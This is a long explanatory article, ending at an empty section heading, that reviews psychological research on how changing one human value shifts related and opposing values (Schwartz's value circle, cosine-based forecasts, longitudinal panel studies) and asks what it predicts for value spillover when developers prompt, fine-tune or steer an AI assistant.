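# What human value-change research predicts about shifting one value in an AI system

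## Values, value hierarchies and the question about AI systems

Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to value conformity more, which means following rules, meeting expectations and avoiding upsetting people. The developers train the assistant on examples of such behaviour and confirm in tests that it behaves as intended. They also want to know what else has changed. The assistant might defer more to custom or propose fewer unusual ideas, although they didn't train it to do either.

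Psychologists have asked a similar question about people since at least the 1970s. They have mainly found that when one of a person's values gains importance, related values tend to rise slightly and conflicting values tend to fall. If language models (the text-producing programs behind AI assistants) follow the same pattern, developers could forecast some side effects before testing for them, but the forecast could mislead them if the pattern depends on causes found only in people.

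### Values and value change in people

A value is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that guides choices across many situations. An attitude is narrower and concerns a particular object or situation. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz writes that people rank their values by importance, and this ranking is their value hierarchy. The ranking matters because most choices involve a conflict between at least two values. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something the employee objects to. Complying serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction. The employee may care about all three, so the decision depends on which ranks higher.

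Researchers usually measure values by questionnaire. According to GESIS, a German social-science institute, the European Social Survey describes 21 imaginary people and asks respondents how similar they are to each. Two of these descriptions measure conformity. One is of someone who thinks people should follow rules even when nobody is watching, and the other is of someone who wants always to behave properly. The respondent's conformity score is the average of the two answers. Analysts often subtract the respondent's average across all 21 descriptions from this score, which is called centring.

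"Value change" has several meanings, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Suppose a firm surveys its staff about conformity twice, a year apart. If every score rises by one point, the group's average changes but people keep the same order from least to most conformist. If half the scores rise by a point and the other half fall by a point, the average stays the same while the order changes. Neither result shows what happened to any one employee's other values. To find out, researchers have to follow each person and check whether a change in one value goes with changes in the rest. This within-person change is the relevant kind for developers who alter one system and compare it with its earlier version.

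### The value circle

Milton Rokeach suggested in 1973 that a change in one value should disturb the whole hierarchy, but his model gave no way to predict which other values would move or in which direction. Schwartz's theory allows such predictions. It defines ten values by the goals they express and arranges them in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so the last one, universalism, is also next to the first, self-direction.

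| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
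| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

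The four groups form two axes at right angles, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz puts tradition and conformity in a single wedge because both subordinate the self to social expectations. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to customs laid down in the past.

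The developers can use the circle to turn their worry into a specific forecast. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues predicted in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* that, in people, an intervention that strengthens some conservation values should strengthen the other conservation values, weaken openness values, and not affect values on the other axis. So if conformity rises, tradition and security should also rise, self-direction and stimulation should fall, and power, achievement, benevolence and universalism should stay about the same. The assistant might then show more respect for custom, be more cautious, offer fewer ideas of its own, and be about as kind and competitive as before.

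Logic does not require opposing values to fall when one value rises. Bardi and colleagues point out that freedom and obedience conflict because pursuing them often leads to opposite behaviour, not because they are antonyms. Schwartz (2022) also notes that people do pursue competing values, but in different acts, at different times and in different settings. An assistant could in principle become stricter about rules and stay just as inventive when asked for a story. Much of the case for extending the forecast to AI systems therefore depends on what causes human values to move together.

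The value circle is also not direct evidence about how values change. Researchers first established it from correlations across people. Those who rated conformity highly, for example, also tended to rate security highly. That pattern could hold across a population without describing how values fit together in any one person. *Does the value circle exist within persons or only across persons* (2017) addressed this by mapping each person's value profile into the same plane as the values, and found clear circles in every sample. This supports a circle within persons, but a profile taken at one moment doesn't show how that person's values change.

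### From an order to a formula

Later researchers turned the circle into arithmetic. The cosine of an angle is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°, which matches the idea that compatible values rise together, unrelated values (about a quarter-turn apart) ignore each other, and conflicting values move in opposite directions. Written as a forecast, the cosine rule is:

predicted shift in another value = k × shift in the target value × cos(angle between the two)

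The target value is the one the intervention is meant to change, and k is a scaling constant that has to come from data. In research on people, the closest parallel to the rule concerns how the ten values correlate with an outside variable, such as an attitude. The correlations often form a wave when plotted in order around the circle. In *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*, Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues built an index of how closely data follow a sine wave, and reported adequate to very good fits in European Social Survey data.

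In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) applied the cosine to language models. They used a finer list of 20 values, spaced 18° apart on the circle, and scored the effects of changing one value by weighting the effect on each other value by the cosine of the angle between the two. A method scores well if it raises the values near the target and lowers those opposite it. They caution that the circle is an idealisation that even human questionnaires recover only approximately, so nobody should expect a perfect match.

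The angles are the weak point. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) explain in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* that Schwartz never proposed equal distances between values, and he told them that his theory states only a circular order. Working the conformity example twice, with k set to 1, shows how much this matters. The first version spaces all ten values 36° apart. The second follows Schwartz's drawing, which puts tradition at the same angle as conformity, and spaces the resulting nine positions 40° apart.

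| Other value | Forecast with ten equal steps | Forecast with tradition and conformity sharing a position |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.81 | +1.00 |
| Security | +0.81 | +0.77 |
| Benevolence | +0.31 | +0.77 |
| Power | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| Universalism | −0.31 | +0.17 |
| Achievement | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| Self-direction | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Hedonism | −0.81 | −0.94 |
| Stimulation | −1.00 | −0.94 |

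In both versions, tradition and security rise, while stimulation, hedonism and self-direction fall. But benevolence rises by 0.31 in one version and by 0.77, as much as security, in the other, and universalism rises in one and falls in the other. With ten equal steps, the other axis is unchanged only on average, because power's rise cancels achievement's fall and benevolence's rise cancels universalism's fall.

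Dividing the circle into more values changes the angles again. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) treats the circle as a continuum, like the colours, and divides it into 19 values. It splits conformity into obeying rules and not upsetting others, a distinction that would also be useful to developers of an assistant. The 20-value list that Abootorabi and colleagues use adds "objectivity", the pursuit of truth and an unbiased worldview, and places it next to self-direction. That is eight steps, or 144°, from rule-following, so the formula predicts that training an assistant to follow rules will reduce its concern for truth by 0.81 times the gain in rule-following. A developer should not put much trust in that number, because it depends on where researchers chose to place the extra value.

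Real data are less regular than either column. Steinmetz and colleagues pooled 318 tables of correlations covering about 251,000 people and sorted them into eight clusters. Three clusters matched the theory well in both statistical fit and the order of the values. In two others, the values clearly did not form a circle. They formed two groups, one of which contained both conservation and self-transcendence. For people like those in these two clusters, a rise in conformity might well raise benevolence and universalism too.

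A looser use of the circle avoids some of this. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which concerns software that detects values in text, also spaces its 19 values equally, but then sorts pairs into bands. It treats values within two steps of each other as compatible and values at least eight steps apart as conflicting, and it requires stronger evidence before assigning two conflicting values to the same text. Bands like these seem about as precise as the theory can support.

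### What a value is in a language model, and how to change one

Applying this research to an AI system requires a definition of "value" that does not assume feelings or needs. A workable definition is a stable tendency in the model's judgments and choices. In this sense, a model values conformity if it favours the rule-abiding option across many different situations.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, show how to measure something close to this. They describe a concrete situation and an action to the model, which responds with a rating on a five-point scale. Each action supports or violates a particular value, so each rating counts as evidence for or against that value, and averaging over many situations gives a score. Their dataset has 29,568 items. They say that they observe value states, meaning judgments in particular situations, and do not infer lasting traits. This caution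 is reasonable, because a model instructed to play a traditionalist will praise tradition, and that praise is little evidence of how it responds without the instruction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) similarly distinguishes values a model expresses intrinsically from values it expresses because a prompt calls for them.

Developers have three main ways to change a value:

- Prompting means putting instructions or worked examples into the text the model reads before it answers, such as "follow established rules and avoid giving offence". The model itself stays the same.
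- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It alters the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.
- Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. In one common method, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one expressing conformity and one neutral, record the internal activity each produces, and average the differences. They then add a multiple of that average whenever the model answers. The weights stay the same.

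### What a forecast could get right or wrong

Human research would give the developers a prior, which is an expectation they hold before measuring and revise using the results. It has to predict spillover, meaning any change, in either direction, in a value that the intervention did not target.

The direction of each change is the easiest part to check. With ten equal steps, the circle predicts that four values will rise and five will fall when conformity goes up, and random guessing would get about half of these right. The values nearest to conformity and those most opposed to it make the fairest test, because their predicted directions stay the same when the angles change. A related attempt, which used personality traits instead of Schwartz's values, suggests how accurate such predictions might be. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), the AI model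 Claude Opus 5.5 drew up a table of expected spillovers from human personality correlations, again using cosines. The table correlated at about 0.33 with the spillovers that fine-tuning produced, so it had some predictive value but left most of the variation unexplained.

A forecast could get the direction of every shift right and still be useless for predicting size. Chen and Shen divide the average shift in each non-target value by the gain in the target, which makes strong and weak interventions comparable. If conformity is the target and rises by 0.20 while stimulation falls by 0.05, the ratio is −0.25. The cosine rule with k at 1 would forecast −1. Human data suggest that k should be well below 1. Bardi and colleagues describe the increases in compatible values as slight. The gradient around the circle can also be shallow when people are not changing. *Value Faces* (2026), which rated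 the values people displayed in conversations, found average correlations of only 0.26 for neighbouring values and −0.17 for opposites.

Human values can rebound after a change. The importance of security, for example, rose after the attacks of September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. Prompting and steering have no equivalent to this, because their effects stop when the developer removes the instruction or the added direction. Fine-tuning is a closer comparison because its effects stay in the weights. Developers would want to know whether the lost self-direction comes back after the next round of training, and whether the added conformity disappears at the same time.

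## Why changing one human value is expected to move others

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a change in one value should spread to others. These lead to different expectations about how fast and how far the other values move, and whether the changes last. Some also explain how values could change together without one affecting another.

### Dissatisfaction with oneself

Rokeach's explanation begins with an inconsistency that a person has had for years without noticing. For example, a student may think of herself as fair-minded but rank equality near the bottom of her values. When a researcher points this out, she becomes dissatisfied with herself and moves equality up to relieve the discomfort. In a talk in December 1970, Rokeach contrasted this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which the clash is between two thoughts that vary with the situation. For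 Rokeach, the clash is always between the self and the person's view of their own behaviour. Two inconsistent values would change nothing unless they made the person feel worse about themselves. McLellan, in a dissertation from the same research programme, also holds that people must discover a clash between a value and their self-conception before they change.

Rokeach's theory doesn't predict which other values will move, and his questionnaire illustrates why. People rank 18 values, so if equality rises from 12th place to 6th, the six values it passes each drop one place, whether or not they are related to equality.

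In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin report that when researchers confronted people with inconsistencies in their values, the amount of change did not depend on whether people thought the information was valid or accepted the researchers' interpretation of their values. This does not fit easily with the theory that people change because they learn something unwelcome about themselves, since believing the information should then matter. Bardi and Goodwin suggest that the procedure also triggers automatic processes.

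### Meeting the same dilemma again and again

Bardi and colleagues extended Schwartz's account of the value circle to explain and predict which values move. Suppose conformity and self-direction have both recently become more important to the employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. The employee now has stronger reasons both to comply and to refuse, and also feels torn when a colleague gives in to a similar request, partly approving and partly disapproving.

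One such episode is probably not disturbing enough to change anything. But as the episodes accumulate, the employee has more reason to resolve the conflict by giving one of the two values less weight. Bardi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neighbouring values. If conformity rises while security falls, the employee feels more drawn to comply but has less reason to play it safe, so the request again produces conflict. Over time, compatible values should return to similar levels of importance, and conflicting values should diverge.

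It is less clear how often people face these dilemmas. Schwartz describes people keeping competing values to separate settings, so someone who follows orders at work and is independent at home may seldom have to choose. The explanation also doesn't specify which value will weaken. An employee who has just come to value conformity more could resolve the conflict by valuing self-direction less, which would be compensatory change, or by valuing conformity less again, which would look like a rebound.

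*Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the general idea. The researchers combined 13 samples of children and adolescents from seven cultural groups, a total of 7,126 people who had reported their values two to six times. They measured how far each participant's initial values departed from the usual structure, for example by giving neighbouring values very different importance. Participants with less coherent values changed more afterwards, and age made no difference to the strength of this link. The link was stronger when the researchers compared each participant with the structure in that participant's own sample than with Schwartz's theoretical circle.

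Repeated conflict would produce this pattern, but so would careless answering. A child who ticks boxes at random will appear to have incoherent values the first time and different values the second. Daniel and colleagues also did not observe the dilemmas. The result makes the conflict explanation more plausible but does not show that conflict caused the change.

### Automatic and effortful change

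Bardi and Goodwin describe two ways a value can start to change. In the automatic route, something in the surroundings activates a schema, a network of associations that people use to interpret events. Their example is a newcomer from a country that puts the group before the individual, whose local flatmate suggests a trip to a spa. Hearing the invitation in the local language makes the newcomer think of pleasure before cost. The newcomer hasn't deliberated about values, so has little opportunity to resist.

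In the effortful route, something makes people think about a value directly. Many people hold their values as truisms they have never worked out reasons for, and having to give reasons can be enough to shift the values. People who already have good arguments for a value tend not to change it, because they can defend it.

Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can start or support these processes:

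- Priming brings a value to mind through a cue. In one experiment, Chinese participants who completed a values questionnaire in English gave individualistic values higher priority than those who completed it in Chinese. This works mainly through the automatic route.
- Adaptation follows a change in circumstances, such as a new job or the birth of a child. New cues work automatically, while frustration with old goals makes people reconsider them.
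- Identification with a new group leads people to adopt its way of interpreting events. They may also think about its values explicitly, so both routes are involved.
- Consistency maintenance includes Rokeach's process. It also covers people who infer what they value from what they see themselves doing. Again both routes can contribute.
- Direct persuasion, as in media campaigns or school programmes, uses the effortful route. Bardi and Goodwin expect a lot of resistance to it, and they think it works best on values that a person holds weakly or already considers important.

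A change by either route is temporary by default, because the older associations are stronger and take over again. It lasts if the same cue or challenge keeps returning, as the local language does for an immigrant. A single event is occasionally enough if it leads the person to think hard about the value and connect it to many parts of life. Bardi and Goodwin count even a momentary shift in questionnaire scores as value change, so their evidence does not always show that a change lasted.

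The model mostly covers how a value begins to change. Bardi and Goodwin explain the effect on other values by the need for a coherent value system. Priming could also explain it. If hearing English brings a whole set of individualistic values to mind, they will all rise together without any of them raising the others.

### Links between values in memory

Cueing one value could also affect others if they are connected in memory. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*, looked for such connections by timing people's answers. In their first experiment, 44 psychology students at Cardiff University rated the importance of paired values, one immediately after the other. The 20 pairs ranged from values of the same type, such as authority and wealth, to values of opposing types, such as honest (benevolence) and intelligent (achievement). The students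 rated the second value faster when it was compatible with the first or conflicted with it than when the two were unrelated.

In the second experiment, another 52 students saw both values at once and chose the more important one. They took longest over compatible pairs and were quickest with conflicting ones. The researchers had predicted this, because people tend to give compatible values similar importance, which makes the choice harder. Compatible pairs were fast in the first experiment but slow in this one, so quicker reading alone can't explain the first result.

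Similarity of meaning was a more serious alternative explanation. "Obedient" might speed up responses to "politeness" just as "bread" speeds up responses to "butter", with no motive involved. In the third experiment, 48 students repeated the rating task and then judged how closely related in meaning each pair was. They did answer faster for pairs with related meanings, but controlling for this hardly changed the effect of position on the value circle. The regression coefficient for the curve, which is negative when answers are slowest at middle distances, went from −103 to −95.

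The experiments support the idea that values are connected in memory by motive as well as meaning, but they don't show that changing one value changes another. Conflicting and compatible values both became quicker to rate, so the connection alone doesn't determine whether a value should rise or fall. Distance on the circle was also only weakly related to how differently students rated the two values in a pair, with correlations of 0.14 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the third. The students had spent five minutes reading a list of values with definitions just before the task, and Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio caution that priming may work differently when other values are not already on a person's mind.

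### Adapting to opportunity and deprivation

Schwartz and Bardi (1997), in *Influences of adaptation to communist rule on value priorities in Eastern Europe*, considered pressure to change from lasting circumstances, rather than from within the person or from a passing cue as in the accounts so far. They predicted that life under communism would strengthen values such as hierarchy and weaken autonomy. As Schwartz later summarised the reasoning, circumstances make some values easy to act on and others hard, and people come to care more about what they can attain and less about what they can't. For example, people whose jobs allow freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less.

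In that example, the job may cause both the rise in self-direction and the fall in conformity. It rewards independence and gives little reason to obey, so conformity could become less important even if self-direction did not change. With a shared cause, a survey would still record the two values moving in opposite directions, as the value circle predicts.

Schwartz makes an exception for security and for power, which includes wealth. People care more about safety and money when they lack them, and less when they have plenty. He explains the exception with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's distinction between deficit needs, which become stronger when they go unmet, and growth needs, which do not.

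The political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a theory of social change on a similar idea. According to his scarcity hypothesis, restated in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008), people prioritise their most pressing needs. When food or safety is scarce, they favour "materialist" goals such as economic growth and order, and when they can take survival for granted, they turn to "post-materialist" goals such as free speech and self-expression. He adds a socialisation hypothesis, that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. A recession should therefore push everyone towards materialism for a while, but lasting change should come mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

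The two theories make the same prediction about insecurity but can make different predictions about freedom. In a country that becomes rich while remaining repressive, Inglehart's theory implies that people will care more about self-expression because their survival is secure. Schwartz and Bardi's theory implies that they will care less about self-direction because they can't act on it.

Researchers also disagree about whether economic security shapes values mainly in youth, as Inglehart argued. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on later post-materialism. Scores depended instead on the economy at the time of the interview, and education explained why younger people scored higher. *The malleability of cultural values* describes broad agreement that insecurity affects values, but continuing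 debate about whether this happens within lifetimes or only between generations.

Schwartz objects in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that Inglehart's questionnaire asks about goals for the country, which depend on current events. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changes how many people count as materialists. If answers to the questionnaire shift quickly in a recession, people may therefore have changed their opinions about policy more than their values.

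The effect of deprivation is easily confused with compensatory change because people often speak of "compensating" for something they lack. If a worker loses a job and starts to care more about security, that is deprivation, because the value rises when its object is missing. If the worker then cares less about excitement because security has become more important, that fall is compensatory. If excitement loses importance only because the worker can no longer afford it, the worker is adapting to a blocked opportunity. The same person could undergo all three changes within a month.

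### How to tell the causes apart

The table lists what each cause implies. The proposals mostly describe processes and don't give numbers, so the entries on size are inferences about who should change most.

| Cause | Speed | Size | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction with oneself | Soon after the person notices the inconsistency | Greatest where a value clashes with self-image, little where it doesn't | Lasting, if the new ranking suits the person's self-image |
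| Repeated conflict | Slow, with the conflicting value moving after the first | Greatest where daily life often forces a choice | Lasting, because old conflicts return if the change reverses |
| Automatic route | Almost immediate | Greatest for values closely tied to the cue | Brief, unless the cue keeps returning |
| Effortful route | As soon as the person thinks the value through | Greatest for values held without reasons | Brief, unless challenges recur or the person thinks deeply |
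| Adaptation to opportunity | Gradual, after circumstances change | Greatest where rewards and barriers change most | As long as the circumstances |
| Deprivation | Quick in a crisis, though Inglehart expects lasting change to take a generation | Greatest where the threat is most severe | Fades once people feel secure, except perhaps after an insecure youth |

Timing is the most useful clue to why conflicting values fall when one value rises. If they fall within an hour of an experiment, repeated conflict can't be the reason, because participants haven't had time to experience it. If they fall months after the first value rose, a single prime is an unlikely cause. A rebound is harder to interpret because it could mean that a threat has passed, that a cue has gone, or that a person has settled a conflict by giving up the newer value.

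Researchers also need to establish whether one value moved another or something else moved both. Studies that follow people through a new job or a war can't easily separate these explanations, because such events affect many values at once. Experiments that target one value can separate them better, provided the procedure doesn't also convey a message about the others. If changed circumstances produced the pattern, it gives developers little reason to expect the same side effects when they alter a single value directly.

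## Studies that follow the same people over time

Bardi and colleagues surveyed four samples of people twice to find out whether changes across a person's whole set of values follow the circle outside the laboratory. Earlier long-term studies had mostly looked at one value at a time, or at the average for a group.

### Four samples measured twice

The largest sample was 811 secondary-school pupils, 15 years old on average and mostly at schools in Germany, who answered at the start and end of a school year. Two samples were students at the University of Kent in England. One group of 129 answered at the start of their first and second years, and the other 119 answered at the start of their first year and three months later. The fourth sample was 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67, who answered twice, two years apart.

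The questionnaires differed too. The pupils compared themselves with descriptions of people, the students rated how far each of 56 items guided their lives, and the Australians repeatedly picked the most and least important value from sets of six. A pattern that appeared in all four samples would be hard to attribute to one age group, language or questionnaire.

Most people kept roughly the same position relative to others. Researchers measure this with a test-retest correlation, which is close to 1 when people stay in the same order from one survey to the next. Among the pupils and students, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.76, depending on the value. Among the Australians it was lower, from 0.26 to 0.58, perhaps because of the longer gap between surveys or the different questionnaire.

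Group averages also changed little, but individuals' scores changed more. Among the pupils, the average score for power rose by 0.19 points on a six-point scale, while the typical pupil's score moved up or down by 0.68 points. For self-direction, the average rose by only 0.04 points, while the typical pupil's score moved by 0.45. Some of this individual movement is measurement error, but it could also include a pattern that doesn't show in group averages.

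### Comparing the changes with the circle

Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's first scores from their second scores, which gave ten change scores per person (eleven for the Australians). They correlated these change scores across people. For example, if the pupils who gained most in conformity tended to lose most in self-direction, the correlation between those two changes would be negative. A correlation compares each pupil's change with the average change, so a shift that everyone shares can't produce that correlation.

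Next they used principal components analysis, which finds a few dimensions that capture as much of the variation as possible, and plotted the values on the first two. Values that rise and fall together appear close to each other on the plot, and values that move in opposite directions appear on opposite sides. The researchers compared the order of the values around the plot with their order in Schwartz's circle. They called a single swap between neighbours a small deviation and anything more a large one.

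The order matched the theory with at most two deviations in every sample. But the two dimensions captured only 33% to 36% of the variation in change. Ten unrelated changes would give at least 20%, and more in a small sample, where chance correlations are larger. The circle therefore describes a real but modest part of how these people's values changed. The rest includes changes specific to one value and measurement error in both surveys.

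Another test used changes in the rank of each value within a person's hierarchy. The researchers drew one map without constraints and another in which the four groups of values had to occupy separate regions, as the theory requires. They compared the maps' "stress", which measures how poorly the distances on a map match the data. By convention, a stress of 0.20 is a fair fit, 0.10 is good and 0 is perfect.

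| Sample | Time between surveys | Variation captured by two dimensions | Stress of free map | Stress of map with the theory's regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 pupils | Nine months | 36% | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| 129 students | One year | 36% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 students | Three months | 33% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 135 Australian adults | Two years | 33% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Imposing the theory worsened the fit only slightly in three samples. It worsened the fit more in the three-month sample, although the stress fell to 0.20 when the researchers let hedonism move freely. Ten points are fairly easy to arrange on a flat map, so low stress isn't a demanding test, and the researchers did not report how much stress shuffled data would produce.

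The researchers controlled for scores at the first survey to check whether the maps of change merely repeated differences that already existed, and the maps stayed much the same. For three of the four samples, they used centred scores, which force rises in some values to be balanced by falls in others, though not necessarily in the opposite values.

### Values that moved the wrong way

The most consistent misfit was that universalism and benevolence swapped places on the circle in three of the four samples. Universalism is next to self-direction, yet people who gained in universalism tended to lose in self-direction. Bardi and colleagues suggest that when people start to care more about equality or the environment, they think first of the personal sacrifices involved. The motive that universalism shares with self-direction, which includes independent judgment, may take longer to have an effect.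 They did not test this explanation, and the pupils already showed the same swap in the first survey.

The swap changes the forecasts for the example of an assistant trained to value conformity. With the values spaced in ten equal steps, the cosine rule forecasts a slight rise in benevolence and a slight fall in universalism. If those two values trade places, it forecasts a slight fall in benevolence and a slight rise in universalism.

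Other departures from the predicted pattern each appeared in only one sample. Among the students surveyed three months apart, a rise in stimulation tended to go with a fall in the neighbouring value, hedonism (r = −0.26), and stimulation appeared near tradition and conformity on the plot. In the one-year student sample, achievement was near the middle of the plot and belonged to neither dimension.

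For the Australians, the researchers split universalism into a social part (equality, social justice, world peace) and a part about nature. Changes in the social part were correlated with changes in security (r = 0.17), but changes in the nature part were not (r = −0.09). One possible reason is that social justice and social order both become more important to people when they get more involved in public affairs.

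Chance could explain some of this. With about 120 people, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.18, so a small sample can easily put a value in the wrong place, or in the right place by luck. The broad opposition between groups of values is more trustworthy than the position of any single value because it recurs across the samples.

These results also can't give the constant k in the cosine rule. Bardi and colleagues report where the values sit relative to each other, but not how many points self-direction falls for each point conformity gains.

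### What comes before a change

The Australians also reported which of 33 life events had happened to them between the surveys. Each event had a score for how disruptive it usually is, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals changed their values more (r = 0.25), so life events accounted for about 6% of the differences in total change. Older people changed slightly less (r = −0.15), but age was only a marginal predictor after the researchers controlled for life events.

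Life events predicted how much people's values changed better than they predicted which values changed. Tradition was the only value that changed more in people with eventful lives, and it did not change in a consistent direction. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and lead others to abandon their beliefs. So even a strong link between events and change would not be enough to predict which value would rise.

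How coherent a person's values are may also predict how much they change. Daniel and colleagues found that the values of children and adolescents changed more afterwards if they were less coherent to begin with. They measured coherence with unfolding, a method that places values and people on the same map so that each person is nearest to the values they rank highest. A person's values count as incoherent if their ranking doesn't match any position on the map.

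Eighty of the 88 correlations between incoherence and later change were positive and significant. The pooled correlations were 0.15 to 0.20 when the researchers used the theoretical circle as the map, and 0.29 to 0.40 when they used a map drawn from the child's own sample.

The theoretical circle may have predicted less because it described these children's individual value hierarchies only a little better than chance. Daniel and colleagues compared each map's stress with the stress from randomly shuffled answers. The theoretical circle's stress was at most 0.04 lower than that of the shuffled data, and in the youngest Polish sample the two were equal to two decimal places. For the samples' own maps, the difference was 0.04 to 0.12. The broad order of values was still similar in both kinds of map. Forecasts of changes in a particular AI system might likewise be more accurate with a map of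 that system's own values.

The study doesn't show that the children's values became more orderly, because the researchers measured change by the largest shift in any one value and by how much the ten shifts differed from each other. A child whose values went from one disorderly pattern to another would score highly on both measures. Dropout was also considerable, and the comparison of the first two surveys used 4,519 of the 7,126 participants.

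Daniel and colleagues add that incoherence may result from change as well as precede it. If one value rises and unbalances the hierarchy, other values may shift later to restore the balance. A survey soon after the first change would then miss part of the spillover. The three-month student sample, which fitted the theory worst, is consistent with this, but one small sample is weak evidence.

### How adults' values change with age

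Larger panels have followed adults for longer. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. They answered about three times each on average, and at most eight times. About half the variation in scores was between people and half was within individuals over time, which at first sight suggests that adults' values change a lot.

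However, very little of the variation within people was a steady trend. Differences in how fast individuals rose or fell accounted for only 1% to 2% of all the variation. Most of the remaining variation within people was movement up and down between surveys, together with measurement error, which this kind of calculation counts as change within a person.

The average yearly trends were tiny. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about a fifth of a standard deviation over a decade. Achievement and stimulation each fell by 0.015 a year, and hedonism rose by 0.008. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no significant average trend. These figures come from centred scores. In the raw ratings of men of average age, universalism stayed flat and the other six values fell, so universalism rose only relative to the others.

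Some trends differed by age. Conformity and benevolence tended to rise among younger adults and fall among older ones. Stimulation and achievement fell among younger adults and levelled off later. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), a study in Germany, also found that values continue to develop in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

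Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, 2022) followed 1,599 people from the same Dutch panel for 12 years and found change mainly among Millennials. They attribute many of the differences between older and younger people to generation, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age. The data can't fully separate the effects of age and generation, because birth year and survey year together determine a person's age.

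The Dutch trends only partly fit the circle. Universalism rose while achievement fell, as the theory predicts, but hedonism and stimulation moved in opposite directions even though they are neighbours. The questionnaire may explain this. It was Rokeach's older list, which covered all of Schwartz's ten values except power, security and tradition. Only one item, "a comfortable life", measured hedonism, and the stimulation score included "a world of beauty", which Bardi and colleagues counted as universalism. This panel is better evidence about how stable values are than about which values move together.

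### Average trends and individual change

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood (2019)*, a review of long-term studies, covered 19 publications and 25 adult samples. It found that values were moderately to highly stable, even through potentially life-changing transitions, and that the small changes that did occur rarely matched theoretical predictions. This is compatible with the results from the four samples, because a person's values can change together in an orderly way even if nobody can predict which of them will change.

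*The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence*, by Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues, reviewed 45 papers on ages 5 to 14, ten of them longitudinal. Children's values became more stable with age. Correlations between one survey and the next were roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for children aged five to seven and 0.4 to 0.8 from the age of ten.

Five of those studies estimated average trends. Openness and self-enhancement tended to rise, and conservation fell in three of the five. Murcia-Álvarez and colleagues conclude that such patterns support the circle's oppositions. The rise in openness and fall in conservation fit that conclusion, but in several studies self-enhancement rose while self-transcendence stayed the same.

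Average trends are also weak evidence about individuals. Suppose that, in a class of 100 children, 50 gain a point in openness with no change in conservation, and the other 50 lose a point in conservation with no change in openness. The class average rises by half a point in openness and falls by half a point in conservation, as the circle predicts. Yet no child both rose in openness and fell in conservation. The correlation between the two changes is +1, because the children whose openness rose are the ones whose conservation did not fall.

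Researchers can also miss a trade-off within individuals if they look only at averages. In a three-year New Zealand panel that Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise, average ratings fell for all four groups of values, including both ends of each axis. People whose openness fell least might still have been the ones whose conservation fell most.

Asking people how their values have changed would be quicker than following them for years. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 934 people in four studies to rate their past, present and future values in one sitting. Students thought that self-transcendence and self-enhancement had both become more important to them and would continue to do so, and they saw little conflict between the two. In a study of 520 members of the public, only some older participants showed signs of recognising trade-offs.

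Perceived change is therefore a poor substitute for measured change. The finding also makes it less likely that the panel results arose because people adjusted their answers to fit a belief that gaining one value means losing its opposite. Most of these participants did not seem to hold that belief.

Just thinking about values over time also affected the students' answers. In a study of 92 students, those who rated their past, present and future values put their present openness at 5.02 on a scale that goes up to 7, while those who rated only the present put it at 4.03. Conservation, the opposite of openness, did not fall in response, at least within a single sitting. After Foad and colleagues centred the scores, the balancing falls appeared in self-transcendence and self-enhancement, which the circle treats as unrelated to openness.

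### Which value moved first

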